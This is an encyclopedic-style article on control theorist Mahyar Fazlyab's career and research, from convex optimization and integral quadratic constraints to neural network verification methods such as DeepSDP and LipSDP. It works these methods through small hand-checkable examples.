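# Mahyar Fazlyab: career and research from control theory to neural network verification

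## Education, appointments and honors

Mahyar Fazlyab is a control theorist and optimization researcher on the faculty of Johns Hopkins University. His best-known work proves limits on how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes. The proofs use tools from two older fields, convex optimization and robust control. Convex optimization is the study of minimization problems in which any local minimum is also the global one. Engineers developed robust control to keep machines stable even when their mathematical model of the machine is partly wrong. Fazlyab's first two degrees are in mechanical engineering and his doctorate is about optimization algorithms, so he came to neural networks fairly late.

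### Degrees and doctoral advisors

Fazlyab earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in 2010 and a master's in the same subject there in 2013. That September he began a doctorate in the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). These dates come from his author biography in *Prediction-Correction Interior-Point Method for Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (Fazlyab, Paternain and colleagues, 2016).

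He left Penn's doctoral program in 2018 with a doctorate and a master's in statistics. Fazlyab (2020) lists both degrees in the biographical note to *Safe deep learning in the feedback loop*, a seminar talk for the University of Southern California. Some profiles call the master's a Wharton degree because Penn's statistics department is part of the Wharton School, the university's business school, but his own note names only Penn.

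Fazlyab's dissertation is *Control Theoretic Methods In Analysis And Design Of Optimization Algorithms* (2018). Penn's record of it lists one other person, Victor M. Preciado, without stating his role, though he was presumably the formal advisor. Accounts of Fazlyab's career usually name Alejandro Ribeiro as a second doctoral advisor. The record does not list Ribeiro, but that does not rule him out. He certainly worked closely with Fazlyab, and co-authored the 2016 paper and, with Fazlyab and colleagues, *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2018).

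Preciado studies networks using control theory and convex optimization, with applications to technological infrastructure and to social and biological networks. Ribeiro's background is in statistical signal processing, the extraction of information from noisy measurements, which he applies to network data and teams of robots. In 2016, Fazlyab listed his own interests as the analysis, optimization and control of dynamical systems, especially networked ones. These interests were close to Preciado's and did not yet include machine learning.

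### From Penn to Johns Hopkins

After his doctorate, Fazlyab stayed in the same department as a postdoctoral researcher, mentored by George J. Pappas and Manfred Morari. Morari had already co-authored the 2018 paper on optimization algorithms with him. By the time Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) wrote *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab was describing his interests as the intersection of optimization, control and machine learning.

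Pappas works on control theory for systems in which software and physical machinery interact, such as drones, groups of robots and energy-efficient buildings. He chaired the department at the time. Morari trained as a chemical engineer and held posts at the California Institute of Technology and ETH Zürich before Penn. Control engineers know him best for model predictive control, a method in which the controller solves an optimization problem to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

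Fazlyab joined Johns Hopkins in 2021 as an assistant professor affiliated with the university's Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS). Career profiles usually list July as his starting month, though they are compiled second-hand. He was teaching soon afterwards. A Johns Hopkins doctoral student who expected to graduate in summer 2022 included his course Modern Convex Optimization in an online list of courses, *Academics*. He has continued to work on verification since the move, most recently in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026).

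### Honors and funding

In 2019 Penn's Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering gave Fazlyab the Joseph and Rosaline Wolf Best Doctoral Dissertation Award, which goes to the best dissertation by one of the department's doctoral candidates (EPM's *Congratulations to Mohamad* (2020)). Fazlyab's award recognized his work on optimization algorithms, which came before the neural network papers that made him better known.

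The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Office of Naval Research funded Fazlyab's doctoral research. The NSF's program on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) and the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported his postdoctoral work. Assured Autonomy funded methods for guaranteeing the safety of autonomous machines with learned components, which closely matched his new subject. The papers' acknowledgments do not list the grant holders.

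### Control theory and feedback

Control theory studies systems that change over time and ways to steer them. Its basic tool is feedback, which means measuring what a system is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference. A car's cruise control, for example, measures speed and adjusts the throttle. The car slows on every hill if the control reacts too weakly, and alternately speeds up and slows down if it reacts too strongly or too late. A control theorist wants to prove that the speed will settle, and that it will still settle when the car is heavier than the designer assumed. The second proof is part of robust control.

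Feedback also makes a neural network's errors more serious. When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes where the vehicle goes and therefore its next input, so one error can lead to others, unlike a mislabeled picture in a photo-sorting program. Fazlyab motivated the 2020 talk by pointing out that a small disturbance, such as sensor noise, can substantially affect the whole system when a network is in the feedback loop.

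### A neural network with two pixels

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and passes every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In symbols, with $W^k$ for the weights, $b^k$ for the biases and $\phi$ for the activation function,

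$$x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k).$$

The last layer has no activation function. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Let an "image" have two pixels, left and right, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The network must label it "plain" or "edge", where an edge means a bright left pixel beside a dark right one. It has two hidden neurons, no biases, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

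$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The score for "plain" is $h_1$ and the score for "edge" is $2h_2$. For the image (0.6, 0.4) the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the label is "plain", with a margin of 0.6.

Now suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.2. Brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one gives (0.8, 0.2). The "plain" score is still 1.0, but the "edge" score is now 1.2, so the label changes. This is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make the network give a wrong output. A change of 0.2 is not small in a two-pixel image, but in a photograph with many thousands of pixels, a change too faint to see can be enough. Perturbations can also occur without any intent to harm. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that compressing, resizing or cropping an image also perturbs it.

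### Testing and verification

Testing means trying some inputs and looking at the results. In the example, a tester might push both pixels to the ends of their allowed range. Three of the four ways to do that leave the label at "plain". Random trials do worse because only one twenty-fourth of the allowed images get the wrong label, so ten trials miss all of them about two times in three. A search that follows the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest would find the bad corner at once in a network this small. In a large network, it may stop at an image that still gets the right label, which shows only that this particular attack failed.

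For the image classifier, verification means proving that the label stays the same for all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some amount, usually written $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.12$, the left pixel lies between 0.48 and 0.72 and the right one between 0.28 and 0.52. The quickest way to bound the margin $h_1 - 2h_2$ is to treat each neuron separately. The smallest possible $h_1$ is 0.76 and the largest possible $h_2$ is 0.44, so the margin is at least $0.76 - 0.88 = -0.12$. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the label stays the same.

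The label is in fact safe. The true worst case is the image (0.72, 0.28), where the margin is still 0.12. The quick bound was too low because it combined the smallest $h_1$, which occurs when the left pixel is dark, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs when the same pixel is bright. It replaced the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, called an over-approximation. If everything in that larger set is safe, the network is proven safe, but an unsafe output there may be a false alarm because the network may be unable to produce it.

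Some methods compute the exact answer for ReLU networks, which avoids false alarms, but in the worst case their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Fazlyab and many others therefore look for over-approximations that are tight and still fast to compute.

### Lipschitz constants

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. In the example, the margin equals $3x_2 - x_1$ when the left pixel is brighter, so raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount cuts the margin by four times that amount. When the right pixel is brighter, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which changes more slowly. If the size of an input change is the largest change in any one pixel, the margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore 4.

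Dividing an image's margin by that number gives a guarantee. The image (0.6, 0.4) has a margin of 0.6, and $0.6/4 = 0.15$, so no change of less than 0.15 per pixel can flip its label. The same division works for any other image because the constant depends only on the network.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is very hard to compute. An upper bound still gives a valid guarantee, but it covers only smaller changes to the input. With a bound of 5, for example, the guarantee for the same image would hold only for changes below 0.12. A method is therefore more useful the closer its bound is to the true constant and the larger the networks it can handle. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), from Fazlyab's postdoctoral years, computes such bounds by semidefinite programming.

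### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex optimization problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, or reverses.) The condition looks arbitrary until one sees what it proves. Consider the expression

$$t\,x^2 - 2xy + 3y^2$$

and ask for the smallest $t$ that keeps it from ever going negative, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. Trying values of $x$ and $y$ would be testing again, and it would never end. But the coefficients fit into a matrix,

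$$\begin{bmatrix} t & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the expression is nonnegative for all $x$ and $y$ exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. That happens when $3t \ge 1$, so the answer is $t = 1/3$. At that value the expression is a perfect square, $(x/\sqrt{3} - \sqrt{3}\,y)^2$, and anyone can see that it is never negative. One finite condition on a matrix has settled infinitely many cases.

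Finding this $t$ means solving a semidefinite program with one unknown. Computers solve practical semidefinite programs, which can have thousands of unknowns. Because the problem is convex, the solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The main limitation is that computing time and memory rise steeply as the matrices grow.

When changes are measured by Euclidean length, squaring both sides of the Lipschitz condition gives a quadratic inequality in which the square of the Lipschitz constant plays the role of $t$ above. If a matrix condition guarantees this inequality for every pair of inputs, the solver can look for the smallest constant that the condition allows. Fazlyab had already used semidefinite programs in the dissertation to prove how fast optimization algorithms approach their solution.

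## Doctoral work: optimization algorithms as feedback systems

Fazlyab's dissertation treats an optimization algorithm as a machine under feedback control. The simplest case is gradient descent, a method for minimizing a function $f$. The gradient of $f$ at a point is the vector of its slopes there, and it points uphill, so the algorithm repeatedly steps the other way:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha u_k, \qquad u_k = \nabla f(x_k).$$

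Here $x_k$ is the current guess, $u_k$ is the gradient at that point, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The two equations form a loop because each takes the other's output as its input, much as a cruise control and a car do. The update rule on the left is linear and known exactly, while the gradient on the right can be a complicated function that differs from one problem to the next. Asking whether the algorithm finds the minimum amounts to asking whether the loop settles, which is a standard question in control theory.

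More elaborate algorithms can also be described as feedback systems. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, adds momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the previous step before taking a gradient step. Its linear part stores two points instead of one, but the gradient enters the loop in the same way. Researchers had mostly proved convergence one algorithm at a time, often with tricks that worked for only that algorithm, whereas the feedback view lets them use a single procedure for many.

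### Quadratic constraints

Control engineers often work with a component whose exact behavior they don't know, such as a valve that responds unevenly. They can replace it in the analysis with a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that the component's input and output always satisfy. Anything they prove from the inequality holds for every component that satisfies it.

For a gradient, the inequality comes from curvature. Suppose the curvature of $f$ always lies between two positive numbers $m$ and $L$, and place the minimizer at 0, where the gradient is zero. In one dimension, the gradient $u$ at a point $x > 0$ must then lie between $mx$ and $Lx$, so $u - mx$ and $Lx - u$ are both nonnegative. For $x < 0$ both are zero or negative. In either case their product is nonnegative:

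$$(u - mx)^\top (Lx - u) \ge 0.$$

The inequality also holds in any number of dimensions, though the proof takes more work. Engineers call it a sector constraint because the graph of $u$ against $x$ lies in the wedge between two straight lines. Fazlyab later wrote similar constraints for the activation functions of neural networks.

The idea is much older than his work. Lur'e and Postnikov studied a known linear system in feedback with an uncertain nonlinear one, and Yakubovich introduced quadratic constraints and a way to combine several of them. Megretski and Rantzer gave the definitive treatment in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997). Integral constraints add up a quadratic expression over time, while the sector constraint is a simpler kind that holds separately at every step.

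*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) applied this theory to optimization algorithms and adapted it to give a rate of convergence as well as prove stability. Drori and Teboulle had already used semidefinite programs to bound such rates, but their programs grew with the number of steps and became laborious to solve beyond a few hundred. The programs in the 2014 paper stay small however long the algorithm runs. Fazlyab's doctoral work on convergence rates starts from that paper.

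### A proof for gradient descent

Take $m = 1$, $L = 10$ and step size $2/11$. In one dimension, the whole proof is an identity:

$$\left(x - \tfrac{2}{11}u\right)^2 + \tfrac{4}{121}(u - x)(10x - u) = \tfrac{81}{121}\,x^2.$$

Expanding the left side confirms the identity, since the $xu$ and $u^2$ terms cancel and $x^2$ is left with the coefficient $1 - 40/121$. The first square is the squared distance to the minimizer after one step. The sector constraint ensures that the next term is never negative, so each step shrinks the squared distance to at most 81/121 of its previous value, and the distance to at most 9/11. Thirty-five steps are enough to cut the distance by a factor of 1,000. The same identity holds in any number of dimensions when inner products replace ordinary products.

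The number 4/121 is a multiplier, a weight on the constraint that the person or computer building the proof is free to choose. For a general multiplier $\lambda$ and a shrinkage factor $\rho$ per step, the proof goes through if the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1-\rho^2 & -\alpha \\ -\alpha & \alpha^2 \end{bmatrix} + \lambda \begin{bmatrix} -mL & \tfrac{L+m}{2} \\ \tfrac{L+m}{2} & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

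has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest such $\rho$ is a semidefinite program. In the example every entry of the matrix comes out as zero, and no other multiplier gives as good a bound. The matrix stays two by two even if $f$ has a million variables. Lessard and colleagues solved the general case by hand and found that $\rho$ is the larger of $|1 - \alpha m|$ and $|1 - \alpha L|$.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show when the algorithm converges faster on a particular function. The function $x^2/2$, with curvature 1, attains the bound exactly, since each step multiplies $x$ by 9/11. So does $5x^2$, with curvature 10, where each step overshoots the minimizer and multiplies $x$ by $-9/11$. But the algorithm reaches the minimizer in one step on $2.75x^2$, which is in the same class.

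### Choosing the constraints

A bound also depends on which constraints are used to derive it. The sector constraint applies to each step separately and ignores that all the gradients come from one function. For gradient descent, this does not loosen the bound, and the 9/11 bound holds even if $f$ changes between steps, provided every version has the same minimizer and curvature limits.

With the sector constraint alone, Lessard and colleagues could prove convergence of Nesterov's method with standard settings only when $L/m$ was below about 11.7. They then added a constraint that links consecutive steps and obtained slightly faster rates than Nesterov's own proof gives. The algorithm was the same in both calculations, so the weak first result came entirely from the choice of constraints.

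A failed proof can also reflect a real flaw in the algorithm. Polyak's heavy-ball method, another momentum scheme, has settings that are ideal for quadratic functions. With those settings, Lessard and colleagues could certify it only up to $L/m \approx 18$, even with the extra constraint. They then constructed a one-dimensional function with $L/m = 25$ on which the method never reaches the minimum.

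### Slower rates

All of this assumes that $m$ is positive. Many functions in machine learning have no positive lower bound on their curvature and can be almost flat near the minimum. With $m = 0$, the formula for gradient descent gives $\rho = 1$ at best, which does not guarantee any progress. The algorithm still converges, but only at a sublinear rate: the error falls like $1/k$ or $1/k^2$ after $k$ steps instead of by a fixed factor at each step. Lessard and colleagues' bounds for this case were within a logarithmic factor of the best known.

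Fazlyab, Ribeiro, Morari and Preciado closed that gap in *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints: Nonstrongly Convex Problems*. Their main tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases as the algorithm runs:

$$V_k = a_k\,\bigl(F(x_k) - F_\star\bigr) + (\xi_k - \xi_\star)^\top P_k\, (\xi_k - \xi_\star).$$

$F$ is the function to minimize and $F_\star$ is its minimum. The state $\xi_k$ holds the information the algorithm carries from one iteration to the next, and $\xi_\star$ is its value at the solution. The analyst chooses the numbers $a_k$ and matrices $P_k$. Lessard and colleagues had used only a distance term like the one on the right. Because neither term is negative, $F(x_k) - F_\star \le V_0/a_k$ whenever $V_k$ never increases. An $a_k$ that grows quickly while meeting this condition therefore proves a fast convergence rate.

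Gradient descent with step $1/L$ shows how this works. Choose $a_k = 2k/L$ and let the distance term be $\|x_k - x_\star\|^2$. For a convex function with curvature at most $L$, each step satisfies

$$f(x_{k+1}) - f(x_k) \le -\tfrac{1}{2L}\|u_k\|^2, \qquad f(x_{k+1}) - f_\star \le u_k^\top(x_k - x_\star) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|u_k\|^2.$$

Add $k$ copies of the left inequality to one copy of the right, multiply by $2/L$, and add the change in squared distance. The terms in $u_k^\top(x_k - x_\star)$ cancel, leaving $V_{k+1} - V_k \le -k\|u_k\|^2/L^2$, which is never positive. The result is the classical bound

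$$f(x_k) - f_\star \le \frac{L\,\|x_0 - x_\star\|^2}{2k}.$$

With $L = 10$ and a starting distance of 1, the bound for gradient descent guarantees an error of at most 0.05 after 100 steps. The corresponding bound for Nesterov's method is below 0.004. Nesterov's method can temporarily increase $f$, so a proof that required $f$ to decrease at every step would fail, but the Lyapunov function $V_k$ never increases.

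Fazlyab and colleagues also covered proximal methods, which minimize a sum of a smooth function and one with kinks. These methods follow each gradient step with a small separate minimization that deals with the kinks. If the second function encodes a constraint, that minimization just moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. The framework recovers these known rates:

| Algorithm | Rate with no floor on curvature ($m = 0$) |
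|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1/k$ |
| Nesterov's accelerated method | $1/k^2$ |
| Proximal gradient method | $1/k$ |
| Accelerated proximal method | $1/k^2$ |
| Gradient descent in continuous time | $1/t$ |
| Nesterov's method in continuous time | $1/t^2$ |

These rates were already known, so the main advance is a single method that produces them all. The method can also run numerically when nobody can guess $a_k$ and $P_k$. For 1,000 steps of Nesterov's method, a standard solver took less than ten seconds, and the resulting bound matched the known one. For functions with $m > 0$, the numerical bounds were slightly better than the textbook rate. The paper uses only constraints that hold separately at each step, and the authors expected constraints linking several steps to improve the bounds further.

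The same matrix conditions can help design algorithms. In one experiment with $L/m = 10$, Fazlyab and colleagues required a safety margin against errors in the gradient. The best settings for Nesterov's method shifted toward smaller steps and more momentum, and convergence slowed. In *Design of First-Order Optimization Algorithms via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Preciado (2018) also treated the step size and momentum as unknowns, along with the convergence rate. These unknowns multiply one another, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. They therefore required certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which is stricter than requiring them to be nonnegative but can be checked with a semidefinite program. They used this approach to design an algorithm with the same structure as Nesterov's.

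### Tracking a moving optimum

The dissertation's other line of work concerns problems that change while the algorithm is solving them, such as following a moving target. *Prediction-Correction Interior-Point Method for Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, with Paternain, Preciado and Ribeiro, treats the algorithm as a system moving in continuous time. Without constraints, its equation is

$$\dot{x} = -H^{-1}\left[\alpha \nabla f + \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla f\right],$$

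where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity of the guess, $\alpha$ is now a gain that sets how strongly it reacts to error, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$.

The term with $\alpha$ is the correction, a continuous version of Newton's method that uses curvature to move toward the current minimum. Suppose the minimum moves along a line at speed $v$, with $f = \tfrac12(x - vt)^2$. Correction alone gives $\dot{x} = -\alpha(x - vt)$, and the guess eventually trails the minimum by a constant $v/\alpha$. The other term is the prediction, which accounts for how the gradient changes with time. Here it adds $v$ to the velocity, so the error decays like $e^{-\alpha t}$. Fazlyab and colleagues prove the same exponential decay for any smooth function whose curvature stays above a positive constant.

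Constraints such as "stay out of this region" enter through a barrier. For a constraint $f_i(x,t) \le 0$, the method adds the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{c(t)}\log\bigl(s(t) - f_i(x,t)\bigr)$$

to the objective. The penalty goes to infinity at the boundary and so keeps the guess inside. The slack $s(t)$ starts large enough to admit any starting point and then shrinks to zero. Meanwhile $c(t)$ grows, which removes the penalty's distortion of the answer. The proof that the guess reaches the true moving optimum also requires that some point always satisfies every constraint strictly, and that the sensitivity of the optimum to the constraints does not grow exponentially.

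The demonstration simulates a disk-shaped robot moving among eight circular obstacles. The space around the obstacles isn't convex, so the simulation uses an existing navigation method. At each moment, this method marks out a convex, collision-free region around the robot and steers toward the point in it nearest the target. Finding that point as the robot moves is a time-varying convex problem. The robot reached a fixed destination from four starting places. It also followed a target moving in a circle, without hitting the obstacles that the target passed over. The navigation method had no guarantee for moving targets, so only the simulation supports this last result.

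On a fixed least-squares problem, where only the barrier changes with time, the method took 17 iterations, compared with 42 for a standard interior-point method. But an alternative that updates the barrier at every iteration without prediction performed comparably, so most of the reduction probably came from the frequent updates.

Ribeiro had worked on the idea before with a different group. *A Class of Prediction-Correction Methods for Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (Simonetto, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2015) sampled an unconstrained problem at regular intervals of length $h$ and showed that prediction reduced the eventual error from order $h$ to order $h^2$, and in some cases $h^4$. *Interior Point Method for Dynamic Constrained Optimization in Continuous Time* (Fazlyab, Paternain and colleagues, 2015) presented a first version of the constrained method and applied it to several agents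 tracking several targets.

The weak point is the prediction term, because a real robot rarely knows exactly how its problem will change. If its estimate of $v$ in the example above is off by $\eta$, the guess trails or leads the optimum by $\eta/\alpha$. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that if the prediction error is bounded, the guess can still get as close to the optimum as the user likes, but greater accuracy needs a higher gain. *$\mathcal{L}_{1}$ Adaptive Optimizer for Online Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (2024) criticizes this version because high gain is bad for numerical stability and because it may be unrealistic to assume one bound on the prediction error that holds everywhere and at all times.

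## Postdoctoral work: proving bounds on neural networks

As a postdoctoral researcher, Fazlyab replaced a neural network's activation functions with quadratic constraints in his analysis, as he had done in his dissertation with the gradient of an unknown function. The activation functions have known formulas, but a network can contain thousands of them feeding into one another, which makes their combined effect hard to work out.

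### The case for guarantees

Many defenses against adversarial perturbations use a known attack to generate inputs that fool the network, then train it to classify them correctly. In their 2019 paper, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas accept that such defenses scale to large networks and work well in practice, but say they can still miss failures. They argue that safety-critical uses, such as self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance, need a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

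Later experience supports the objection. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) note in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that several defenses with good reported results later failed against stronger attacks. However, a proof covers only the specified set of inputs, so a guarantee for small changes in brightness does not cover a rotated image.

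### From a network to a semidefinite program

The 2019 method, DeepSDP, can be worked through by hand on the two-pixel classifier from the first section. The image is (0.6, 0.4), each pixel may change by up to 0.12, and the goal is to show that the margin $h_1 - 2h_2$ stays positive.

The method begins by describing the input set with quadratic inequalities:

$$(x_1 - 0.48)(0.72 - x_1) \ge 0, \qquad (x_2 - 0.28)(0.52 - x_2) \ge 0.$$

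Each product is nonnegative exactly when the pixel is within its allowed range. Fazlyab and colleagues give similar descriptions for ellipsoids and for regions with flat sides.

Next come the activation functions. A quick calculation of ranges shows that the input to $h_1$ is always positive, so $h_1$ is simply $x_1 + x_2$. The input to $h_2$ lies between $-0.04$ and 0.44, so this neuron can be on or off. Three constraints replace it:

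$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2\,(x_1 - x_2 - h_2) = 0.$$

The equation requires $h_2$ to be either 0 or $x_1 - x_2$, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two, so together they describe ReLU exactly. For smooth activation functions, the constraints only define a region that contains the curve.

The S-procedure, a technique from robust control, then combines the constraints. It gives each one a multiplier and looks for a weighted sum that implies the desired result. In this case, one such sum is

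$$x_1 + x_2 - 2h_2 - 0.12 = \tfrac{25}{6}(x_1 - 0.48)(0.72 - x_1) + \tfrac{25}{2}(x_2 - 0.28)(0.52 - x_2) + \tfrac{50}{11}h_2(x_1 - x_2 - h_2) + r.$$

With $u = x_1 - 0.72$, $v = x_2 - 0.28$ and $w = h_2 - 0.44$, the remainder is

$$r = \tfrac{25}{6}u^2 + \tfrac{25}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{50}{11}w(w - u + v).$$

The matrix of $r$ has no negative eigenvalue, so $r$ is never negative. No other term on the right can be negative for an allowed image, so the margin is at least 0.12. This bound equals the true worst case, whereas treating each neuron separately gave a bound of only $-0.12$.

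In a real network, a semidefinite program finds the multipliers. It can also treat the 0.12 as an unknown and find the best bound the method can prove. For a network with several layers, DeepSDP stacks all the neurons' values into one vector, so a single matrix condition covers the whole network. Bounding the output in several directions gives an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs.

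As with any over-approximation, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but the method may fail to find a certificate for a network that is safe. This can happen even when the constraints describe every neuron exactly.

DeepSDP can also use the fact that all neurons share one activation function. Let neurons $i$ and $j$ have inputs $z_i, z_j$ and outputs $h_i, h_j$. Both points lie on the ReLU curve, so the line joining them has a slope between 0 and 1:

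$$(h_i - h_j)\bigl[(z_i - z_j) - (h_i - h_j)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

In the experiments, coupling neurons within one layer did not improve the bounds, but coupling neurons across layers made them considerably tighter. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so coupling every pair is impractical even in medium-sized networks. Most pairs were redundant, but the authors could not tell in advance which ones would help.

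### Tightness and closed-loop tests

Fazlyab and colleagues compared upper bounds on the output of random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each of which could change by up to 0.2. Mixed-integer programming, which searches over the neurons' on-off patterns, gave the exact values. They also included an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and a linear-programming relaxation that requires less computation. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each depth.

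| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP bound | Earlier SDP bound | Linear-programming bound | DeepSDP time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 |

At two layers, DeepSDP's average bound is about 24% above the exact value. At five layers, it is 18% below the earlier SDP's bound, and the linear program's bound is almost 14 times as large as DeepSDP's. But there are no exact values beyond two layers, so the results do not show how loose DeepSDP's bound becomes in deeper networks. The exact method already took 26 seconds on average at two layers, up from 0.04 seconds at one.

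In another experiment, the researchers put a network in a feedback loop. They trained the network, which had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, on 6,284 sample states to imitate a model predictive controller for an unstable system with two state variables. The network avoids the optimization problem that the controller must solve repeatedly, but the controller's guarantees do not automatically apply to the network.

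DeepSDP proved that if both state variables start in the box between $-0.65$ and 0.65, they stay there forever. It only had to check one step, because if every state in the box moves to another state in the box, the same argument applies at the next step. The certified box is much smaller than the permitted range of $-5$ to 5, but no controller could make that whole range safe, because from the state (5, 5) the first variable jumps to at least 11 under any controller.

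The experiment also bounded the motion over four steps, using the over-approximation from each step as the starting set for the next, so any looseness carries forward. Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas developed this kind of analysis further in Reach-SDP (2020), which uses quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming to bound the states that a linear system controlled by a network can reach.

### LipSDP

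A DeepSDP certificate covers one input set, so certifying a thousand images takes a thousand proofs, whereas a single Lipschitz bound works for all of them. Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Morari and Pappas presented LipSDP, a method for computing such a bound, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. Its bound $L$ applies to the whole vector of scores, measured in Euclidean length, so the guarantee for an image is its margin divided by $\sqrt{2}L$ instead of $L$.

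LipSDP compares two inputs. If a ReLU neuron's input changes by $d$ and its output by $p$, then $p$ lies between 0 and $d$, so $p(d-p) \ge 0$. For a network with one hidden layer, combining these constraints gives the condition

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & (W^0)^\top T \\ T W^0 & -2T + (W^1)^\top W^1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and $T$ is a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. If the condition holds, the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$, and the solver looks for the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies the condition.

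The network $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The simplest general bound on this constant is the product of the weight matrices' norms, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. Both norms here are $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2.

LipSDP does better. Suppose $x$ changes by $d$ and the two neurons' outputs change by $p$ and $q$. With both multipliers equal to 1, the proof is the identity

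$$d^2 - (p-q)^2 = 2p(d-p) + 2q(d-q) + (d-p-q)^2.$$

Nothing on the right can be negative, so $f$ never changes by more than $x$ does, and the bound is exactly 1. Setting both multipliers to a larger number $\lambda$ still proves a bound, but a weaker one, $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

LipSDP is not always exact. The function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives a bound of 2. The matrix condition does not include the biases, so the bound has to hold for any choice of biases. With both biases set to 1, the function becomes $\max(0,x+1) - \max(0,1-x)$, which has slope 2 near zero.

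The method has two sound versions. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but less accurate. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for the larger network.

To bound a deep network, one can split it into blocks of layers and multiply the blocks' bounds. With blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a network of 500 layers and 50,000 hidden neurons, and LipSDP-Layer took about 4. Splitting makes the bound somewhat less accurate, raising it from 36.482 to 37.668 for a small random network in an example on the code page by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019).

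*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* tested the accuracy of its bounds on networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than the two competing methods. Its bounds also nearly matched the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the paper treats as a lower limit on the true constant. But for a ReLU network, this norm is guaranteed to be a lower limit only if some input activates every neuron at once. For $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the best bound obtainable from the weights and slope limits alone, but not necessarily to the true constant.

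### The coupling error

The original paper had a third version, LipSDP-Network, which added constraints between pairs of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate. For $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$, both neurons' inputs change by the same $d$, so the coupling constraint becomes

$$(p-q)\bigl[(d-d)-(p-q)\bigr] = -(p-q)^2 \ge 0.$$

This forces $p = q$, and the program gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. That would make $f$ constant, but $f$ rises from 0 to 1.

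DeepSDP's coupling is valid because it relates two neurons at one input, so their values are two points on the same curve. In the example, the neurons' inputs are $x$ and $x-1$, and the constraint correctly implies that $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. But the change in a neuron's output depends on where on the curve it begins. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron moves along the sloping part of ReLU and the second along the flat part, so the two changes need not obey a common slope limit. The original proof shifted the activation function to each neuron's starting point, then treated the shifted functions as identical.

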